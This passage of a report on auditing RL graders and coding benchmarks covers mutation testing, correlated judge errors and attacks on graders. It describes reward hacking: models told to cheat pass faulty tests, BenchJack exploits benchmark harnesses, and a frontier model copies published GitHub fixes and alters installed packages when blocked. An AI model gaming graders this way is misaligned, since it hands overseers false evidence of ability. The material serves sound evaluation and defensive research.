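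By February 2026, OpenAI was recommending SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Since both reviews covered only flagged tasks, they would have missed any broken tasks the filter missed, just as the software in the ImageNet audit missed many wrong labels.

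The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher.

### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final round of model-assisted audits had flagged. The 480 repaired or removed tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean 66% of the graders gave wrong scores. For 223 of the tasks, the only specific change was to files used in grading, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests when only a few mattered.

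The researchers used a blind solve to check each repaired instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, solved the task from the new text, and the researchers kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The tests expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". The engineers corrected the instruction to tell agents to remove the ".app" ending. They didn't loosen the test, because that would have changed what the benchmark measured.

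Strong models also helped by acting as extra solvers. The researchers ran four combinations of model and supporting software on every task and had another model examine the failures. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that comparing the instructions with the tests and reference solutions had missed. Some faults appear only when a capable solver writes a reasonable solution that the task author didn't expect.

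On the final set, the reference solution passes every task and an empty attempt fails them all. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passes 99.4% of them.

### Why wrong solutions are harder to supply

A pass rate of 99.4% is good evidence that the tests now reject few correct solutions, but weak evidence that they reject wrong ones. In Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a model prompted to cheat got wrong solutions past the repaired tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

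False negatives are easier to find than false positives. A false negative shows up when the grader rejects a correct solution. Anyone who can do the task can supply a correct solution, and each honest attempt may differ from the reference in a way that exposes an unfair test. The failure then gives the buyer a specific case to investigate. Finding a false positive requires a wrong solution that the grader accepts, which is harder because there are endless ways to be wrong, the grader rejects most wrong solutions, and nobody complains about an undeserved pass.

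The repair of SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern. Of the 480 tasks that the researchers repaired or removed, 403 mainly had faults that make correct solutions fail. The main fault was insufficient tests in only 34, and instructions that gave away part of the answer in another 22. In one task with insufficient tests, a program could pass with a cache that never stored or returned anything. The engineers removed 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests rather than write new ones, and added a single check to the other. Rajan's result suggests that many more tasks had the same problem, but models made the final judgement that those solutions were wrong, and no person reviewed them.

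### Mutation testing

Instead of imagining wrong solutions one by one, a buyer can manufacture them. Mutation testing makes small changes to a correct program and checks whether the tests notice. The changed programs are called mutants. Here are five mutants of the median program:

| Change to the reference solution | Is it wrong? | Three-list grader |
|---|---|---|
| Don't sort the list | yes | rejects |
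| For odd lengths, return the element before the middle | yes | rejects |
| For even lengths, divide by 3 instead of 2 | yes | accepts |
| For even lengths, return only one of the middle elements | yes | accepts |
| Sort from largest to smallest | no | accepts |

Both of the wrong mutants that pass change the last line of the program, so the buyer can find the missing test for even-length lists without anyone having thought of such lists in advance. The last mutant is harmless, because the median is the same whichever way the list is sorted. Someone has to recognise harmless mutants like this one, or the buyer will try to fix a grader that was correct.

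The main assumption is that small changes to a correct solution are a good substitute for the mistakes that matter. Software engineers justify it by arguing that programmers usually write nearly correct programs, and that tests that catch small faults tend to catch larger ones. But the programs a policy writes in training don't have to be nearly correct. If the buyer adds the test `median([1, 2, 3, 10]) == 2.5`, the grader rejects all four wrong mutants. It still accepts a program that stores the four expected answers, which no small change to the reference solution would produce.

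Even so, simple mutants can expose serious weaknesses. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 graders for computer tasks, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 of the tasks, the researchers changed the most important number in the finished document, the kind of error that could make a financial report useless. None of the 38 graders failed the document, and 25 still gave it a perfect score. The other 13 detected the error, but it counted for so little that the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%.

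This is a seller's own study, and it supports the grading method that Scale promotes. It also covers graders written by models, so it may not apply to ones that experts write. But a buyer could repeat the test on any delivery that includes a reference answer for each task.

A small penalty can still matter in training. Suppose eight of 16 attempts get the key number right and score 1, and the other eight get it wrong and score 0.96. If nothing else differs, DeepSeek's formula gives the right ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, just as if the wrong ones had scored 0. But if other criteria raise the standard deviation of the scores to 0.2, a wrong number lowers an attempt's advantage by only about 0.2. Shi and colleagues recommend making such a number a condition for passing, so that good formatting can't make up for getting it wrong.

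### Work that is done correctly but has side effects

Abrich used hand-written mutants to test the graders of AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone apps, and WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Each mutant was a correct run with one change. Some left out part of the work or entered a wrong value, and others did everything the task required and then did something extra. A separate check of the stored data confirmed what each run had changed.

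The graders caught the ordinary mistakes, rejecting 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work. The other nine were harmless because the field the agent skipped already contained the right value.

The tests were much worse at catching extra changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct run sends three requests, and Abrich's mutant sent one of them twice. The tests compared each request with the amount that person owed but didn't count the requests, so the mutant passed. Repeating the last action changed the data in five of the 16 task types Abrich examined, and the tests missed the repeat in two of those five. A test that counted the new records caught both without rejecting any correct runs.

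In 36 WorkArena runs, Abrich filled in a field that the task hadn't mentioned. All 36 passed when the grader ran once, after the agent submitted the form. WorkArena checks for such changes, but it stores the warning in the web page, and submitting the form usually loads a new page before the grader reads it. Running the grader after every field caught most of the unwanted changes, but it still missed all eight cases in which the last field the agent filled in was a text field or a link to another record.

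Abrich wrote the mutants after reading the graders' code, so the contrast between ordinary mistakes and side effects partly reflects where Abrich chose to look. The 36 WorkArena runs covered only 12 fields on two forms, and 48 other planned comparisons produced no usable result. The study therefore shows that these gaps exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Abrich also runs a company whose products include tools that check whether automated actions had the intended effect.

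Nobody has tested whether models would learn to exploit these gaps in training. Three published training methods use a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner task, and all three would give full reward to a run with the duplicate request. A correct run gets the same reward, so the reward doesn't directly favor the duplicate, but it also doesn't discourage a model that already repeats requests. In 29 of 249 older runs that created payment requests, the agent repeated one, although all 29 runs failed the task.

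### Mutating outputs instead of programs

Many graders receive only a result, such as a table or a map, and not a program. Rajan took the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in 780 ways, for example by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with "not a number". Of the 40 graders, 35 accepted nothing clearly wrong, and four accepted results that were off by more than the task allowed. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the best values were missing.

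Rajan had prompted models to cheat, and they had found none of these five faults. An attacker looks for a way to avoid the work, while mutation can reveal too wide a tolerance or a column the grader never reads.

### Sampling tasks and sampling outputs

Random spot checks are still useful when the buyer samples tasks. Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 tasks, each with its own grader, and applies all these checks to a random 60. If 18 graders are defective, the best estimate of the defect rate in the batch is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 43%. If none is defective, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5%. Sampling works here because the batch is fixed, as with the bicycle photos.

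The estimate covers only defects that the checks can detect. If they find half of all faulty graders, a measured rate of 30% means the true rate is 60%. Rajan's 23 out of 100 is also an estimate of this kind, and suggests that roughly 16% to 32% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks accept a wrong solution that this attacker could find.

Sampling one grader's outputs instead shows how often it is wrong about the attempts that models make now. Abrich cites an audit in which Gao and Zhou examined 300 AppWorld runs and found evidence consistent with all 220 recorded successes. By the rule of three, fewer than about 1.4% of successes in similar runs should be undeserved. But the audit didn't check for side effects, and it might have missed the duplicate payment request even if it had. None of the 89 successful runs that created payment requests in the older AppWorld data made a duplicate request,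 so a reviewer could have read all 89 without learning that the tests would accept one.

A large sample spread over many graders can still miss a flaw in any one of them. A buyer who reads five outputs from each of 60 tasks reads 300 in total, but has a 59% chance of missing a flaw that affects 10% of one task's outputs. Zhang's check of the MBPP tests used 16 programs per task and still missed many weak tests.

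An old sample can also mislead when the model being graded changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model, grading without an answer key, accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one. That study compared different models, and Gupta and Joshi found no direct measurement of how far a spot check understates the errors that a single model learns to exploit during training.

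## Do second opinions and track records work for graders?

A second grader or reviewer usually helps, but often much less than one would expect from the numbers, because graders tend to accept the same wrong work and reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. An author's track record can be even less informative, since a high approval rate may only mean that earlier reviewers missed the author's mistakes.

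To get second opinions on a label, the buyer pays several people to label the same photo and takes a vote. The buyer can do something similar with graders by commissioning several for one task, asking several people to review one grader, or having a panel of language models judge each attempt.

Suppose two programmers separately write graders for the median task, and each grader accepts 10% of wrong attempts. If their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong attempts will pass both. But if both programmers forgot lists of even length, the graders may accept the same wrong attempts, and 10% could still pass. Requiring both graders to accept also means rejecting more correct work. If each independently rejects 10% of it, the pair will reject 19%.

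### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having people separately write several versions of a program and using the majority output. The expected benefits of this method, called N-version programming, depended on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities.

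Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They received 15 worked examples, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a trusted program.

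Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They actually failed together on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

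About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Experience didn't reliably prevent shared faults, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with other programs.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who promoted N-version programming, and some of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults. They also said UCLA's experiment had produced different results. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Programs with different faults can fail on the same input.

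The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but it also cites a replication. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs developed by a method closely related to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

Voting still helped, as the average failure rates in the reply show:

| Experiment | Inputs | One version | Three versions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
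| NASA | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly, at UCLA | 100 | 27% | 20% |

In the first experiment, three versions failed about 17 times less often than one. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed roughly 600 times less often. Kelly's inputs may have been chosen because they were difficult, so Kelly's row isn't a fair comparison with the others.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

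People can work separately and still make the same mistakes because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, express this with a function θ(x), the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programs and an input, all chosen at random,

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

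If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two programs will almost always fail together more often than independence predicts.

For graders, x can be a wrong attempt and θ(x) the share of authors whose grader would accept it. Suppose θ(x) is 0 for 99% of wrong attempts and 0.5 for the other 1%. On average, one grader then accepts 0.5% of wrong attempts, and two graders both accept the same 0.25%. If their errors were independent, they would both accept only 0.0025%, 100 times less.

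In an illustrative example from Eckhardt and Lee, one version of a program fails on about one input in 5,000. Having five versions vote reduces failures by a factor of about 100. If their failures were independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. If more than half of programmers would fail on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

The same problem affects reviewers. Suppose half of all grader flaws are obvious and half are obscure, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the obscure ones, or half of all flaws. Three reviewers together would miss about 36% of the flaws, nearly all of them obscure. If every flaw were equally hard to find, they would miss only 12.5%.

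In their reply, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. It therefore makes sense to give reviewers different jobs. One could solve the task without seeing the tests, another could check the grader with mutants, and a third could try to cheat.

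### Do models make different mistakes?

Language models can now write the extra versions cheaply, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI-written programs. They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. About 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

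Many programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language often made no difference. Among the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Even so, the average number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that two shared. The experiment covers only one problem, and each combination produced only one program.

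*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

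These studies tested ordinary programs rather than graders, but a buyer who asks a model for five sets of tests should expect a similar problem, especially if the task description is ambiguous or a case is easy to forget.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Gupta and Joshi report that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. The figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

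effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. To calculate r, Kohli marked each judge as right or wrong on each item and correlated those marks for every pair of judges.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's errors have variance v, the average of n equally correlated judges has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The average of m independent judges has variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives m, the number of effective votes. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.44,

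9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 ÷ 4.52 ≈ 2.0

However many judges the buyer adds, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 2.3 in this case.

The correlation of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two responses. Kohli also used three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer.

| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel is right | Best single judge is right |
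|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best judge matched or beat the panel on every test, but a buyer would need questions with known answers to identify that judge. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

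More complex ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. The Dawid-Skene method assumes independent errors, and on MNLI it did slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step on MNLI raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

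Newer models are more accurate but can share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

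The number of effective votes doesn't measure how accurate a panel is, though. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier judges with five smaller open models. This mixed panel had 3.8 effective votes but was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies were right 93.3% of the time. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate.

A panel can also beat all of its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, a panel outperformed every individual judge even though the 21 combinations of model and prompt had an error correlation of 0.36, making them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so a new model family added more than a new prompt. But the benefit of mixing families isn't consistent. Kohli's three most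 correlated pairs each matched models from different families.

An average correlation can also hide a problem in part of the panel. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. Gold questions can supply those examples.

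### What training does to a panel

These studies measured errors on outputs that nobody had optimised to fool the panel. In training, if every grader must accept an attempt, the policy only needs to find one that fools them all, even if such attempts are very rare at first.

Suppose two graders never reject correct work and each wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the policy's starting attempts. One attempt in 100,000 is wrongly accepted by both. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.009, so by the formula they are worth 1.98 votes, almost as good as two independent graders.

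Under the idealised training described earlier, which doesn't change the ratio between accepted attempts, this much of the rewarded work would be wrong:

| Honest success rate before training | With one grader | If both must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 99% | 50% |
| One in 10 million | over 99.9% | 99% |

The second grader helps a lot on questions the policy can sometimes answer. On the hardest questions it makes little difference, because the rare attempts that fool both graders are still more common than honest answers. So the protection depends on how often the policy can fool all the graders at once compared with how often it can do the task. Average agreement on ordinary outputs doesn't measure this.

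The buyer would need about 300,000 starting attempts for a 95% chance of including one that fools both graders. An expert would only have to read the attempts that both accept, which makes the check more practical, but it would still miss an even rarer trick. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failure rates have to be extremely low, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

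Averaging the graders' scores gives less protection than requiring all of them to accept. Suppose one of 16 attempts fools one of three graders and scores 1/3, while the other 15 score zero. DeepSeek's formula divides by the standard deviation, so this attempt gets the same advantage as if it had fooled all three. The policy can learn to fool one grader first and the others later.

Some tricks work on many judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols or generic opening phrases produced average false positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Each rate is for one judge, so they don't show how often the same response would fool all three. But adding another judge of the same kind could provide little protection if the same phrase also fools it.

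Graders that work in different ways may share fewer weaknesses. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that simple patterns fooled judges in up to 77.9% of cases when the judges generated a written verdict, while models trained only to classify answers remained robust. For the median task, a buyer could combine unit tests with a model that reads the code. The tests would reject a function with a persuasive comment but no working code, and the model would probably flag one that stores the expected answers. A function that mishandles even-length lists could still pass if the tests include no such list and the model does not catch the mistake.

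### What an author's record can show

The share of an author's earlier graders that passed review reflects only the flaws that reviewers found. A buyer who uses it to choose between authors can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

Suppose two authors each submit 1,000 graders, and 100 from each author have a serious flaw. The first author's flaws are obvious, so reviewers reject all 100 flawed graders and approve the other 900. The second author's flaws are obscure, so reviewers reject only ten and approve the other 990. The second author has the higher approval rate, 99% compared with 90%, but about 9% of that author's approved graders are flawed, while none of the first author's are.

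Labels have this problem too, but a later buyer can usually recheck a sample of them. Some grader flaws become visible only after a policy has trained on the task. By then the seller has been paid, and the buyer may have no reason to report the flaw publicly. The buyer may privately blacklist the seller, but that doesn't help other buyers.

A more useful record would list the flaws found in use, along with how many tasks and how much training the grader was used for. Finding no flaws in a million graded attempts per task is much stronger evidence than finding none in a thousand. The record should also name the models that were graded, because a stronger model may find tricks that a weaker one missed.

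Public benchmarks can provide part of such a track record. For example, the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 give a repair rate per task but not per unit of training, and that rate is for the whole benchmark rather than for individual authors.

A clean track record is weak evidence unless it covers many tasks. If buyers have trained on 20 of an author's tasks and found no flaws, the 95% upper bound on the author's flaw rate is still about 14%. That figure assumes that the next tasks will be similar and that the buyers would have noticed any flaw. The second assumption fails if they watched only the rewards.

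## How many graders fail under deliberate attack, and do repairs hold?

Researchers who tried to cheat graders have succeeded on between under 2% and nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, depending on the attacker as well as the graders. Repairs usually stop the attack that prompted them, but new attacks often succeed, and some repairs make graders reject correct work.

The attacker is normally a language model that a researcher has told to earn the reward without doing the task. An attack tests a grader better than a random spot check does because it searches for wrong work that the grader accepts, which training can also find. An expert who reads 300 random attempts will probably miss the rare number list that fools the maths grader, but an attacker might produce it on the first try.

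An attacker differs from a policy in training because it has instructions to cheat and can reason about how the grader probably works. The policy gets only rewards, but it may get them for millions of attempts. Either could find a flaw that the other misses.

### Graders with bugs put in on purpose

Some attacks don't need a language model. In fuzzing, a program generates many odd inputs and feeds them to the software under test. In June 2026, Ray fuzzed pairs of graders that checked maths answers, tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software) or short Python programs. Each pair had a loose grader and a strict one, and both graded the same cases.

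| What the graders check | Wrong work the loose grader accepts | Wrong work the strict grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Python programs | 55.7% | 0% |

Ray deliberately put the bugs into the loose graders and chose wrong answers that would trigger them, so these rates don't estimate how often real graders fail. The zeros also apply only to the generated cases.

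The study is more useful for showing which checks matter. Requiring a marked final answer cut the maths grader's false positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3% in a step-by-step test. For tool calls, checking the values in the request as well as the tool's name gave the largest gain, cutting the false positive rate from 74.8% to 37.4%.

The bugs also took very few tries to find. A search that picked from a fixed pool of responses earned an undeserved reward within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four tries in all 100.

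Ray also tested existing software on the maths cases. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the task required a marked final answer. A stricter checker, built on the mathematics library SymPy, accepted none of the 60.

The stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for math-verify, but neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers. Ray argues that a strict checker can still reject correct answers when they come in several valid formats. The audit of maths checkers described at the start of this report supports that.

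### The same tests with a stronger attacker

Rajan studied graders that people actually use by attacking 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and was told not to submit that solution. It could propose up to three patches (sets of code changes). Rajan counted a task as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference solution.

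The audit's November 2026 version gives these rates, with averages of three runs for Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference excerpt | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row. A newer model found more than twice as many hackable tasks, and hiding part of the reference solution removed almost half of its successes. Repeated attempts also found more hackable tasks. Each run with the excerpt broke 28 or 29 tasks, and the three runs together broke 35, or 71%.

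The 22% defect rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the graders, so reporting it without naming the attacker makes little sense. A developer who trains a model much stronger than Sonnet 4 should expect that model to be able to exploit more of these tests than Sonnet 4 could.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the grader. Rajan used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four benchmarks from 2026, usually making one attempt with only what an agent would see and one with the tests as well. It got wrong solutions past the graders on 23 of 100 repaired SWE-Bench Pro tasks, as mentioned earlier, and on 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. It succeeded on only 2 of 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 from a set of scientific tasks. A separate agent with up to an hour for each scientific task, but no access to the tests, didn't succeed on any of the 61 it finished.

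The 49 tasks in the table come from only two of SWE-bench Verified's 12 software projects, so the exact rates may not hold for the rest of the benchmark. Leaderboard results don't settle the question either. Across 134 public submissions, pass rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 found any passing patch, including the correct one. Most of the gap therefore probably reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, with or without hacking.

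### Is the accepted patch really wrong?

An attacker trying to cheat may solve the task by accident. When Rajan withheld the reference excerpt, 28 of the 91 passing patches from Sonnet 5.5 were the reference fix. The model had named one of them "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small correction, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be that correction. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, which are public.

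The first version of the audit gave a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, or 14 of 49 tasks. On three of the 14, the only passing patches were the reference fix with at most trivial differences in wording. Excluding these three from the 14 gave the current rate of 22.4%.

To find such cases, Rajan compared the text of each passing patch with the reference solution. If they differed, a model wrote a short program that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The program ran on both versions, and any difference in the results showed that the patch behaved differently. This was more reliable than reading the patches, because two programs can look different and do the same thing.

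Running the code can show that a patch differs from the reference solution, but a different patch can still be right. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reference solution does everything the task requires and also contains choices that the task left open. In the median task, returning None for an empty list could be such a choice, so a program that raises an error instead would also be correct.

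They therefore accept a new test as evidence against a solution only if it meets three conditions:

- The test checks something that the task requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The solution under suspicion fails it.

The reference solution guards against tests with a wrong expected value, and the task description guards against tests that fail solutions over harmless differences. With both safeguards in place, Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. The success rate across all attempts fell from 50.6% to 33.2%. These were ordinary attempts by models that were supposed to solve the tasks.

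On DeepSWE, one of the same five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, while Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong solutions among 1,344 passing ones, or 0.9%. The two studies examined different models and attempts, but much of the gap may come from how they judged differences. In Rajan's study, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer on something the task stated, but a difference counted only if two models called it wrong and a stricter review confirmed it. So 0.9% is a low estimate, and 43.5% could include some differences that a stricter reviewer would excuse. Models made the final judgements in both studies, so a human review of the disputed cases would help.

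### Wrong fixes in released training data

The same comparison works on data already used for training. SWE-smith, a project that generates coding tasks, released 5,016 attempts that its developers had used to train a coding model. They had kept each attempt because its patch passed the task's tests, so any wrong patch among them must have passed a faulty grader.

Rajan tested 873 of these patches, one per task, and 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on an input that the bug report described. A model reviewed those cases and judged 60 of the patches to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the 873. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong, so the rate is 6.4% if both models have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. In a second released training set, R2E-Gym, the first model judged 26 of 485 patches wrong, or 5.4%.

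Some of these patches checked for the exact inputs used in the tests and handled only those. Others fixed only part of the bug, or dropped a security check that the original program had. In 15 of the harmless cases, the trained patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did, so the reference can be at fault too.

No person reviewed these verdicts, and the tasks came from a limited selection of software projects. Rajan also didn't measure whether the wrong fixes made the trained models worse. Abrich cites a separate study in which making half of the training graders too permissive lowered models' true ability by 7 points.

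### Flaws that open a whole benchmark

An attacker can also ignore the individual tests and look for a flaw in the software that runs them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a tool that does this. It reads a benchmark's code, traces how it computes the score, looks for known types of flaw, and then writes and runs an exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

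BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet 4 had found weak tests on only 22.4% of the tasks in the other audit. The rates differ because one flaw in shared software can determine the result of every task, however good each task's tests are.

The tool found 219 flaws in eight classes, which include letting the agent and the grader share an environment, leaving answers where the agent can reach them, running the agent's code inside the grader, and trusting test results that the agent can alter. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

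A coding agent then patched each benchmark against the exploit. The original exploits almost stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, which had better separation between the agent and the grader. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could hack fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of the four, and none on two of them. Wang and colleagues concluded that patching the code wasn't enough for benchmarks that ran the agent and grader together, and that their design had to change. BenchJack both found the flaws and tested the repairs, so another attacker might still have got through.

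Models also look for other exploits when one is blocked. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it could solve only 237 of them. Some agents without network access then changed the installed packages, and those changes didn't appear in their submitted patches.

### Attack, repair and attack again

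*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* and an earlier version of the same method let language models do the repairs as well as the attacks. In the newer version, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to repair graders and stronger models to test the results. The process has four steps:

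1. **Isolate the grader.** The software runs the reference solution and records which files it changes. The grader then runs in a separate environment and receives only the files on the resulting list.
2. **Attack.** A model reads the grader's code and has three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. Another model judges whether a success was really a cheat.
3. **Repair.** A third model, the fixer, changes the grader, the agent's environment or the list of files that the grader receives.
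4. **Validate.** A repair has to pass three gates. A reviewing model checks that it hasn't removed a necessary check or changed the task. The repaired grader must accept every stored correct solution. Then a model that sees only the task instructions must solve the task and pass.

If a repair fails a gate, the fixer can try again. If it passes, the next attack targets the repaired grader. The process runs for up to 15 rounds.

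Zeng and colleagues tried this on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded, with three attempts per task in each row.

| What Claude Opus 5 was asked to do | Original grader | After isolation | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheat, with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheat, with a list of published tricks | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
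| Cheat, with sight of the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation alone accounted for more than two thirds of the drop from 69.9% to 12.1%. It worked especially well against the published tricks, which mostly tampered with the software that ran the tests. But it hardly helped when Opus 5 could read the grader's code, because the model could then target what the grader failed to check.

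Even after all the repairs, Opus 5 beat the grader in most attempts when it could see the grader's code. A policy in training usually can't see the code, but the rewards for thousands of attempts may reveal some of the same information. Neither 12.1% nor 63.1% therefore predicts how often a policy would learn to cheat.

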